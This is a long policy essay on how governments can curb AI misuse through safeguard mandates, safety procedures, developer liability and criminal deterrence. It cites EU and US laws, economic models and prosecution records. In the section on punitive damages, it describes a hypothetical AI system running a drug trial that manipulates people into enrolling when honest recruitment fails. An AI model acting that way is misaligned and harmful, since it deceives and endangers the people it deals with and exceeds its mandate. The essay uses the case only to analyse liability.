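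The EU has written performance standards for AI in words instead of numbers. Its nudification ban requires general image generators to have safeguards that "reliably prevent" the forbidden material. The recitals treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Another EU rule requires providers to mark AI-generated output in a machine-readable format, using methods that are effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". Jarovsky puts the maximum fine for breaking this rule at €15 million or 3% of turnover. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on how to comply.

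Neither rule states how often a safeguard may fail. A numerical limit would give companies more certainty, but it would be harder to maintain than the one for bottle caps because users of image generators share prompts online that defeat the filters. A model that passed a fixed test in January might fail against the methods in use by March. Developers could also train a model to refuse the requests in the test without making it much safer in general.

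### Duties to have and follow safety procedures

For the most capable models, legislators have mainly required developers to follow procedures, because nobody can list in advance everything such a model might help someone do. The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computational operations. The developer must test the model, including by simulating attacks on it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later.

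California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the act protects employees who raise concerns.

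SB 53 does not define how much risk is acceptable, so a developer that promises little in its framework has little to violate. Because the framework is published, critics can at least notice how little it promises. The penalty is also modest, since $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the main duties.

| Law | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
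|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban | Providers of AI systems, and organisations that use them to make the forbidden material | €35 million or 7% of turnover | In application since 2 December 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | No fine in the act; private suits for at least $1,000 per violation | In force since 1 January 2026; reporting duty starts in July 2027 |
| EU marking rule | Providers of systems that generate synthetic content | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In application since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December for older systems |
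| EU systemic-risk duties | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | In application since August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with the main duties on the largest | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |

### Rules that go out of date

Legislators usually know less about AI than the companies they regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour some regulation of frontier developers, say that lawmakers are generalists with little time for the subject and that the government is short of technical expertise. Their main example is the threshold of 10^26 training operations in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill.

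OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before it answers and does better with more time to reason, in the same month as the veto. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini would almost certainly not have been covered by the bill, because the bill counted the computing used to train a model but not the computing used to run it. They add that even training compute is hard to count, since a regulator would have to decide, for example, whether to include failed training runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data. A threshold based directly on dangerous abilities would avoid these problems but would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities. SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, still uses the 10^26 threshold.

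The EU's experience also supports the objection. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council acknowledged that technical standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in medical devices, had arrived late. The delay helped make compliance more burdensome than they expected, and they postponed the duties. California changed its approach to children's chatbot use even faster, taking eleven months to replace a reminder every three hours with a default one-hour limit. Legislators can evidently revise a specific rule quickly when the subject has public attention, but most technical rules never get that much attention.

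Procedural duties reduce this problem because the company, which knows its product best, writes the safety plan and can revise it when the product changes. A standard that refers to the state of the art also becomes stricter as safeguards improve, without a new vote. Under either approach, the government still needs experts who can judge whether a plan is good enough or merely satisfies a checklist.

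The objection is also weaker for some harms than for others. A legislator does not need to understand how an image generator works to prohibit it from undressing real people without their consent. Writing a useful rule about models that might help someone attack a power grid is much harder, because the legislator would have to predict what the models will be able to do.

A federal liability shield could make matters worse. Tran expects that states might retreat to narrow mandates, which would be safer from legal challenge, and that this could sharpen regulation or limit what states attempt. Narrow, specific rules are also the most likely to need frequent revision.

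### Regulating the company

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose "entity-based" regulation, which would decide who is regulated by the characteristics of the company rather than the properties of its models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Such spending changes more slowly than model design, and legislators can follow it more easily. The threshold would also exempt start-ups.

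Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A drug regulator can approve an individual drug because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank regulator supervises the whole bank because a failure in the bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. They argue that AI is closer to banking because developers keep changing their systems and new ways to attack those systems keep appearing. Some dangers, such as an employee sabotaging a company's safety systems or a foreign government stealing its training methods, do not come from any single model.

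A law that requires a safety report for every new model has to define "new", which is difficult when developers constantly adjust and combine existing models. An entity-based law also avoids this problem, because a company could report at regular intervals on the dangerous abilities it had found and the precautions it had taken. It would report sooner if it made a decision likely to add substantial risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be, with options ranging from simple disclosure, through a chief risk officer who reports to the board, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

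A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that corporate and banking law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. They admit they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers below the threshold, and they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

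This limitation matters for everyday misuse because a company that sells an undressing app or a voice-cloning subscription is unlikely to spend anything close to $1 billion a year on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that their law would deal with such companies. Their proposal addresses the problem of outdated rules mainly for frontier developers and catastrophic risks. SB 53 already goes partway toward their proposal by combining a revenue test with a compute threshold. A legislature that wanted to make small companies prevent fraud or sexual images would still need rules on products, though it could describe those harms without predicting what next year's models will do.

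## The case for making developers pay for misuse they could have prevented

With developer liability, legislators do not have to choose the safeguards. A voice-cloning service could record consent, monitor accounts or do neither, but it would have to compensate fraud victims if a court found it had been careless. Economists have studied for decades when liability works better than direct regulation, and much depends on whether the company would really have to pay.

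### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that people misuse an AI product 1,000 times a year and that each misuse causes $50,000 of harm, or $50 million a year. A safeguard that costs $4 million a year would stop 60% of these misuses, after allowing for displacement. It would prevent $30 million of harm a year, leaving society $26 million better off after the cost of the safeguard.

The misusers have little financial reason to stop. If each of them has $5,000 and the authorities catch 2%, each expects to pay $100 on average. Victims would recover about $100,000 a year from them, out of losses of $50 million. Prison is an additional threat, but it does not compensate anyone.

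A developer that never pays for the harm has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If it pays for a share *q* of the harm, the safeguard saves it *q* × $30 million. It will buy the safeguard only if that saving exceeds the $4 million cost, so *q* must be greater than about 13%. If one victim in four sues successfully and recovers the whole loss, *q* is 25% and the developer buys the safeguard. If only one in ten does, the developer doesn't buy it, and society loses the $26 million net benefit.

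An enforced mandate secures the safeguard whatever the value of *q*. But a regulator might mistakenly require a version that costs $40 million and works no better. Society would then spend $40 million to prevent $30 million of harm, leaving it $10 million worse off than with no safeguard. A developer that paid for all the harm would not choose that version, because doing so would save it at most $30 million.

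| Rule | What the safeguard saves the developer | What the developer does | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer never pays | $0 | Does not buy it | No gain |
| Developer pays for 10% of the harm | $3 million | Does not buy it | No gain |
| Developer pays for 25% of the harm | $7.5 million | Buys it for $4 million | Gains $26 million |
| Correct mandate | Makes no difference | Buys it for $4 million | Gains $26 million |
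| Mistaken mandate | Makes no difference | Buys the $40 million version | Loses $10 million |

### Choosing between liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

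An AI developer usually knows more than a regulator about how its product works and what a safeguard would cost. This favours liability, because a regulator with poor information could make the $40 million mistake. But the regulator may know more about the misuse itself, since it can collect reports from victims across many products.

A large developer could compensate the victims of many frauds, but a small voice-cloning company might go bankrupt after the first few judgments. Suppose the developer in the example is liable for all the harm from misuse but has only $5 million. If it skips the safeguard, it loses all of it to victims. If it buys the safeguard, it spends $4 million and then loses its last $1 million to the victims of the remaining misuses. It ends up with nothing either way, so liability gives it no reason to buy the safeguard.

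For much AI misuse, the main difficulty with making developers pay is probably that nobody would sue. Someone who loses $500 to a phishing email will rarely learn whether a model wrote it, or which one, and few lawyers would take a case over $500. Lawsuits over larger frauds are more promising, especially when the output can be traced. For example, ElevenLabs could match the fake Biden recording to its own technology, so a victim of a similar call would have had some evidence about whom to sue.

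Liability can cost less to administer than regulation because courts act only when someone has suffered harm and sues, while a regulator has to supervise every company. But each trial is expensive, so if thousands of people suffer small, similar losses, one rule may cost much less than thousands of lawsuits.

Shavell thought existing law broadly followed these considerations. It left ordinary accidents mainly to liability, but it regulated activities that posed serious hazards to health or the environment. Pollution is a typical case for regulation because its effects are often widespread and hard to trace to a source. AI-written phishing has the same features, which is a reason not to rely on lawsuits alone to prevent it.

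### Why using both is generally best

Shavell set out the comparison formally in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In the model, a company spends an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would cause harm *h*. Society wants to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

Society's cost = *x* + *p(x)* × *h*

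A company that faces only liability minimises something smaller:

Company's cost = *x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident and *y* is the value of the company's assets. (The worked example combined the chance of a successful suit and the share of the loss recovered into a single *q*.) The formula uses min(*h*, *y*), the lesser of the harm and the assets, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If victims sometimes don't sue, or if the harm exceeds the assets, the company spends too little on care. It still spends more when its product is more dangerous, at least until the harm exceeds its assets.

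Regulation fails in a different way, because the regulator in the model knows how risk varies across the industry but not how risky each company is. It therefore has to set one standard, which suits a company of average risk. A single rule would probably be too strict for homework apps and too lenient for image generators.

Shavell found that it is generally best to combine safety standards with liability, so that each company must meet the standard and also pay for harm it causes. The most dangerous companies then do more than the standard requires because they fear having to pay. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would without liability, which spares the least dangerous companies some unnecessary expense.

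There are two exceptions. If lawsuits are very unlikely or companies have very few assets, liability changes nobody's behaviour, so regulation alone does just as well. An offshore undressing site with no reachable assets is a good example. If victims always sue and companies can always pay, liability alone gives every company the right incentive, and a standard would only interfere with that incentive. Most AI misuse doesn't meet these conditions.

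The model assumes that harm depends on a single party's care, which is an important limitation here because misuse also depends on someone else's decision to commit a crime. The result still applies to the developer's part in the harm, but it does not establish how much the misuser should pay or how much effort the police should make. The formal model also leaves out the cost of running courts and agencies, which could outweigh a small advantage from using both.

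### Whether meeting a standard should end liability

In Shavell's joint system, a company that meets the standard remains fully liable. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, examined when meeting the standard should reduce that liability. They start from the fact that courts make mistakes. A court may wrongly decide that a safe product needed more precautions, and fear of losing such a lawsuit may keep a company from launching the product. This matters most when the product would benefit society by more than the company could earn from it.

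A regulator can reduce the problem by judging in advance whether a product is safe. If the regulator never mistook an unsafe product for a safe one, approval should end liability. Since regulators also make mistakes, Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that compliance should still end liability if society would be better off with the unsafe product than without it. Otherwise, compliance should only reduce the damages, so that some companies with unsafe products stay out of the market. They suggest that full protection from liability might suit some medicines with very high social benefits, but not cars or aeroplanes.

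A general writing assistant might pass this test, since it could well do more good than harm even with poor filters. An image generator that readily generates nude images of real people would be less likely to pass. Complying with the rules should therefore at most reduce the liability of developers of such image generators, not make them immune.

The theory also gives a reason to be wary of safe harbours that depend on disclosure, such as the one in Senator Lummis's RISE Act. The argument for ending liability holds only if someone has checked that the product is safe, and a company can publish an accurate description of an unsafe model.

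### Negligence, strict liability and design defects

Courts have several ways to make a company pay. Under negligence, the plaintiff must prove that the company owed a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the plaintiff's loss. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness, so someone who keeps a tiger must pay for its bites no matter how good the cage was.

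Some product liability claims are called strict liability but often resemble negligence. In many US states, a plaintiff who alleges a design defect has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger. Courts in other states ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A plaintiff can also argue that the company failed to warn of a danger.

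In a voice-cloning case, a plaintiff could cite Descript's recorded statement of consent as evidence that a safer design was available and affordable. One company's voluntary safeguard can therefore raise the legal standard for its competitors. The same reasoning helps a defendant if no company has found a safeguard that works.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for the harm that remains after a company has taken reasonable care. In the worked example, $20 million of harm remains after the developer buys the safeguard. The developer would pay nothing for that harm under a perfectly applied negligence rule, but the full amount under strict liability. Strict liability would therefore give the developer a reason to look for a better safeguard that no court yet expects, but it would also make the developer pay for misuse that nobody could have prevented.

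Misuse complicates all these claims. A manufacturer generally has to plan for misuse that it could reasonably foresee. A furniture maker, for example, should expect children to climb on a chest of drawers. Deliberate crime is a harder case, because a court may decide that the criminal's choice was a superseding cause, which relieves the manufacturer of responsibility for the victim's harm.

In two American cases about terrorism, courts decided whether claims against manufacturers could proceed based partly on whether the companies should have foreseen the attack. After the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center, its owner sued companies that made fertiliser ingredients, arguing that they could have sold a version that was harder to turn into a bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999). The bombers had combined the ingredients with other chemicals,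 and the court held that the companies could not reasonably have foreseen the bombing. After the attacks of September 2001, victims' families sued Boeing over cockpit doors that hijackers could force open. A federal judge refused to dismiss those claims in 2003, because the door was meant partly to protect the cockpit from intruders and hijacking was a danger Boeing should have foreseen.

A voice-cloning service without a consent check looks more like the cockpit door, because impersonation is the obvious danger of copying a voice and a consent check exists to prevent it. A writing assistant that helped with one paragraph of a fraudster's email looks more like the fertiliser. Many cases will fall between these two, so it is hard to predict how much developers would have to pay under existing law.

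A misuser who fine-tunes an open-weight model to remove its refusals has changed the product, as the bombers did. But people do this so often that a developer would struggle to call it unforeseeable. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model.

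Even a plaintiff with a good legal argument may lack evidence. The Future of Life Institute proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm, arguing that victims cannot prove negligence when a few companies hold the records of design, training and safety decisions. Contrary to the institute's claim, proving negligence is not always impossible, because plaintiffs can demand documents once a lawsuit is under way. But it is still expensive, and a victim has to know enough to start the suit.

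### What Garcia decided

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether product liability applies to a chatbot. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes how the court allowed such a claim against the developer to proceed. In her May 2025 order, the federal judge in Florida distinguished defects in the app's design, which could support the claim, from the ideas the chatbot expressed. She was also not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech under the First Amendment.

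The order mattered because software companies have often argued that they provide a service or publish information rather than sell a product. But the judge was ruling on a request to dismiss the case before trial, and at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true. She did not find that the chatbot was defective or that it had caused the teenager's death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided those questions.

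The case did not settle whether a developer must pay for a user's crime, because no one had misused the product. One trial judge's order also does not bind other courts. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), where defence lawyers write about product liability, pointed out in December 2025 that no court had yet decided whether a chatbot's maker was liable in such litigation. A developer could reasonably conclude from *Garcia* that a court might hear a claim about its design, but not that the claim would succeed.

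*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for false statements in its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check the facts themselves. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, welcomes the prospect of Google having to invest until such errors are very rare. However, his argument concerns a system's own mistakes, which a company can measure and correct more easily than it can predict how fraudsters will misuse the system.

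### Weil's argument for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks negligence law requires too little of AI developers. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to be equally narrow about AI. If a developer does the usual training and testing, and someone then bypasses the safeguards to run a huge internet scam, the developer will probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

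Weil proposes that courts treat the development of frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. Developers would pay for foreseeable harm that arose from the danger, however careful they had been. His main reason is that nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems safe, so following today's best practice may not be enough. A developer that had to pay for the remaining harm might delay a release until better safeguards existed.

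In a letter about California's SB 1047, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, preferred a standard closer to negligence. It proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm. That would be fairer to a company that took every known precaution. Weil objects that the company would then have little financial reason to discover better ones.

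Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, adds an argument about victims who are not customers. A customer harmed by a product can switch to a competitor, but a pensioner deceived by a scammer with a cloned voice was never the voice-cloning company's customer. Without liability, the company earns the subscription fee and the pensioner bears the loss. This is a good argument for making developers pay something, and it applies to most of the misuse that product mandates target.

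The dynamite comparison is less convincing for ordinary misuse. The legal rule covers activities that are uncommon and dangerous even when people take care. Training a frontier model might qualify, but selling voice clones or writing software is much more common. American courts have also been reluctant to extend the rule from people who use dangerous things to companies that make them. In *Perkins v. F.I.E.* (1985), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to handgun makers because the injuries came from the use of the guns, not their sale.

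Weil replies that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. This distinction is sound, and it weakens the hammer comparison that opponents of developer liability make. But it supports negligence at least as well as strict liability, since it gives a reason to make developers pay for harm they could have prevented without explaining why they should also pay for harm they couldn't.

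### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil acknowledges that strict liability is limited because a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets and insurance. He proposes increasing the damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part when it cannot recruit enough of them honestly. The injured participants could sue for their own losses, but Weil would also make the responsible company pay for the risk that a similar system might have done something far more destructive.

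Suppose, using invented figures, that one catastrophe costing $1 trillion happens for every 1,000 near misses. Punitive damages would then be $1 billion per near miss, which a large developer might be able to pay. If there were only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the damages would be $100 billion per near miss. Weil concedes that his proposal would probably fail in the second case and that the government might then need to approve models before release.

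Two objections seem serious. The court would have to estimate the size and probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about both. The damages might also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If the victims of a near miss lost $10 million, punitive damages of $1 billion would be a hundred times the compensation. A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by requiring insurance or charging a fee for risky development, but those measures would be as much regulation as liability.

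### Other replies to Weil

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, has argued that judges lack the technical expertise to decide AI cases consistently, and that different rules in each state would hurt small developers most. Weil, in a reply to Frazier, says Frazier also thinks it is too early to apply tort law while norms about AI are still forming.

Weil answers that strict liability requires less technical judgement than negligence, because the court does not have to decide which precautions were reasonable. A company would also have the same task in every state that adopted the rule, which is to make its product safe enough to justify the cost of the harm. He is right about precautions, but a court would still have to decide whether the AI system caused the loss and how much blame belonged to the person who misused it. Companies would also face a different rule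 in states that kept negligence.

One objection is that liability would discourage innovation by leading developers to withhold useful products. Weil responds that they would do so only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when society should want them to hesitate. This assumes that a developer can collect enough of the benefits, for instance through higher prices. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's theory concerns companies that cannot, and a developer that gives away an open-weight model is an obvious example.

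Weil accepts other limits. Safety research benefits every developer, so each will do too little of it, even if it must pay for the harm it causes. Election interference may leave no individual with a legal claim. A developer might move abroad, where victims could find it hard to collect damages.

His best-known legislative proposal is also narrower than his general argument. Rhode Island's SB 358, which he helped design, would make the developer pay when an AI system behaved wrongfully and neither the user nor a company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. If a user deliberately directed the system to commit fraud, this rule would not apply. The victim would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product liability, and courts would still have to decide how the user's intervening crime affects the developer's liability.

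### Bills to widen liability

Republican senator Josh Hawley argued at a hearing on 30 September 2026 that AI companies should answer for what their agents do. If a company made a product recklessly and it shut down a bank or a hospital's emergency room, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that most of his Republican colleagues on the subcommittee were more concerned about falling behind China.

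Hawley and Democratic senator Chris Murphy then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) reports that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. People who operate agents would be liable for reckless use that causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to install reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. Both could face civil claims and criminal charges.

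The bill's provision for developers resembles negligence, a familiar standard in civil claims. Negligence is more contentious as a basis for criminal punishment, which normally requires something worse than carelessness. Murphy said that executives could go to prison. A developer with reasonable safeguards would have a defence, so much would depend on what juries considered reasonable.

The law professor Paul Ohm told the hearing that existing hacking laws can be hard to apply because prosecutors must prove intent. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute. He also recommended strict liability when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. That would cover misuse such as an attack on a hospital that seriously injured patients, but not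 most frauds.

Reports conflict about whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they planned to. Congress has not passed it.

Senator Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025 with Democrat Dick Durbin. The bill would classify AI systems as products, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. People could sue developers for negligent design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or a product so defective that it was unreasonably dangerous. The last would be a form of strict liability.

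The bill would also allow suits against deployers that modified or misused a system without authorisation. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from a case if the developer was available and able to pay. That would direct claims towards the company best placed to change the model, while leaving the victim someone to sue if the developer was unavailable or unable to pay. A more debatable provision, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, would apply the act to harm that occurred before it became law. This would help existing victims, but it cannot change the precautions companies took at the time.

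Democrat Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, the House liability draft of October 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Covering third parties matters because most victims of misuse have no contract with the developer.

The duty of care that Senate negotiators discussed in September would give the government a larger role. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

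Advocates have also tried to prevent companies from passing the cost to one another. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on product liability would allow joint and several liability, which usually lets a victim collect the full amount from any responsible company. That company can then seek contributions from the others. LawAI, a think tank, recommends the same rule to Congress. The rule would help victims when a small deployer could not pay, although a developer might end up paying for a deployer's mistakes as well as its own.

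### Bills to narrow liability

The White House's third-party clause and the RISE Act would narrow liability, but Congress has enacted neither. Some drafts combine protection from state regulation with new liability. Senator Blackburn's would override certain state AI rules and create a federal duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the bill would also let states pass more protective laws, so it might give developers little uniformity.

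In Illinois, SB 3444 would protect developers of frontier models from liability for some of the largest harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The recklessness condition would leave some incentive to take care, but a merely careless developer could avoid paying. By Schwartzstein and Shleifer's reasoning, publishing a report is a weak reason to give so much protection unless someone also checks whether the safeguards work.

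Illinois enacted a different AI safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The governor signed it on 6 July, and it requires large developers to report on risks from their models, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). It also requires annual independent audits of their safety practices, according to Edinger's *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). These audits could give courts better evidence of whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

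## Does the threat of punishment reduce misuse?

Product mandates and developer liability would be less necessary if the threat of prison already stopped most misuse. Criminologists call this effect deterrence. In the model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968, a potential offender weighs what he would gain from a crime against the punishment he can expect:

Expected punishment = probability of punishment × severity of punishment

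A 1% chance of ten years in prison and a 10% chance of one year both give an expected sentence of about five weeks. If people responded only to the expected sentence, a government could employ fewer police and make up the difference with longer sentences.

### Certainty and severity

Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the likelihood of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. He bases this on five studies that he considers convincing. In an experiment on unpaid court fines, the near-certainty of a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with only one serious conviction, but the cost of such long imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

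The other three studies found no deterrent effect. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect on homicides. In Florida, offending did not fall detectably at 18, when young people start to face the harsher adult courts. In a national survey, young men who turned 18 thought their risk of jail for stealing a car had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

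Nagin infers that lengthening a short sentence can deter crime, while lengthening a long one does little. Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed the economic research in *Criminal Deterrence* and likewise found considerable evidence that crime responds to policing, but far less evidence that it responds to harsher penalties. One explanation, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), is that offenders know little about the sentences for particular crimes. Another is that people who are arrested can lose their jobs and their families' respect before they are sentenced. That could matter a great deal to a man who makes sexual images of a colleague, but much less to a fraudster working under a false name in another country.

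Most of this research concerns theft, violence and other offences that police patrols can interrupt. Nagin recommends putting more police where crime is concentrated, which has no obvious equivalent for someone using an image generator alone. The general finding probably still applies to AI misuse, since a penalty does little to deter someone who doesn't expect to be caught, but the effects may not be the same size online.

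### Why the chance of punishment is low

Before a court can punish anyone, a victim has to report the misuse, the police have to identify the offender, and prosecutors have to bring a case and win it. Suppose, with invented figures, that victims report 20% of misuses, the police identify the offender in 10% of those cases, prosecutors charge half of those identified, and courts convict 90% of those charged. The chance of conviction is then 0.9%. If the sentence is two years, the expected punishment is less than a week. Doubling the sentence would add about another week. If the police could identify 40% of offenders, the expected punishment would rise to almost four weeks, and the chance of arrest would quadruple.

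Unreported harm lowers the first of these figures. In its report on internet crime in 2025, the FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It received 22,364, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That is about $40,000 per complaint, which suggests that a few people lost very large sums or that people with small losses seldom complained. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that the FBI said its AI figures could be too low. Since the FBI has no comparable figure for earlier years, we cannot tell from its count whether prosecutions are reducing this kind of fraud.

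Anonymity makes offenders harder to identify. Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public, *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), that investigators usually can't tell which AI service someone used without access to that person's devices or browser history. The report adds that sites often buy several web addresses so they can stay online if they lose one. Koltai also said investigators face an overwhelming amount of content. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, a lawyer who handles deepfake cases, said the police were still learning how realistic the images could be. He had never seen such a case two years earlier, and now had five or six at a time.

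In most of Faranda-Diedrich's cases, both the victims and the offenders were 14 to 16 years old. Prosecutors may reasonably hesitate to seek prison for children, and the Florida study gives little reason to think that harsher sentences would have deterred them.

Prosecuting foreign offenders also requires getting evidence and suspects across borders. Police can do this when a case is large enough, but governments are unlikely to make the same effort for one victim who lost $500. Italian police alerted the United States to CFake, a site that published sexual deepfakes of famous women, and shared their evidence with France under a treaty on cybercrime. On 10 June 2026, French authorities arrested a man in Nice whom they accused of helping to run the site, and American authorities seized its two web addresses, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake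 nudes of famous women* (2026). French investigators counted about 300,000 images of 14,000 people.

### The enforcement record

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is the main American criminal law on sexual deepfakes. It prohibits knowingly publishing an intimate "digital forgery" of an identifiable person without consent. If the victim is an adult, the forgery must also be intended to cause harm or actually cause it, and must not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor (Beck, *Fake Images and Real Victims*).

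James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, was the first person convicted under the act. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking, and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. He sent harassing messages to at least six women, including former girlfriends. According to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he made a fake pornographic video of one woman with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He also put the faces of local boys into sexual videos. He had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone.

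On 8 September 2026, a judge sentenced a man to 15 years in prison in the first sentencing under the Take It Down Act (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). This shows that people who misuse AI can receive long sentences, but most of the 15 years must be for his other crimes, because his single count under the act carried at most three years. Prosecutors could also have charged much of his conduct before the act existed.

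Beck counted two more federal defendants by July 2026. Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026) names them as Cornelius Shannon, 51, and Arturo Hernandez, 20. Federal agents arrested them separately in May. Prosecutors accuse Hernandez of publishing about 113 albums of sexual images of roughly 50 women.

Prosecutors have relied on older laws for other misuse, including the voice-cloning fraud for which David Sanchez received a 47-month sentence in November 2026. In September 2026 a federal judge in Utah sentenced Jared Marsh to five years for possessing about 20 photographs of children that someone had altered to make them appear naked. The charge was possession of child pornography, according to the Justice Department's *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (2026).

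The OnlyFake case had a milder result. Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail* reports that a Manhattan judge decided the year a Ukrainian developer had already spent in jail was sufficient punishment for running OnlyFake, an AI-driven website that faked identity documents. He ran the tool that other people used, so his case is better evidence of the risk to someone who sells a criminal service than of the risk to its customers.

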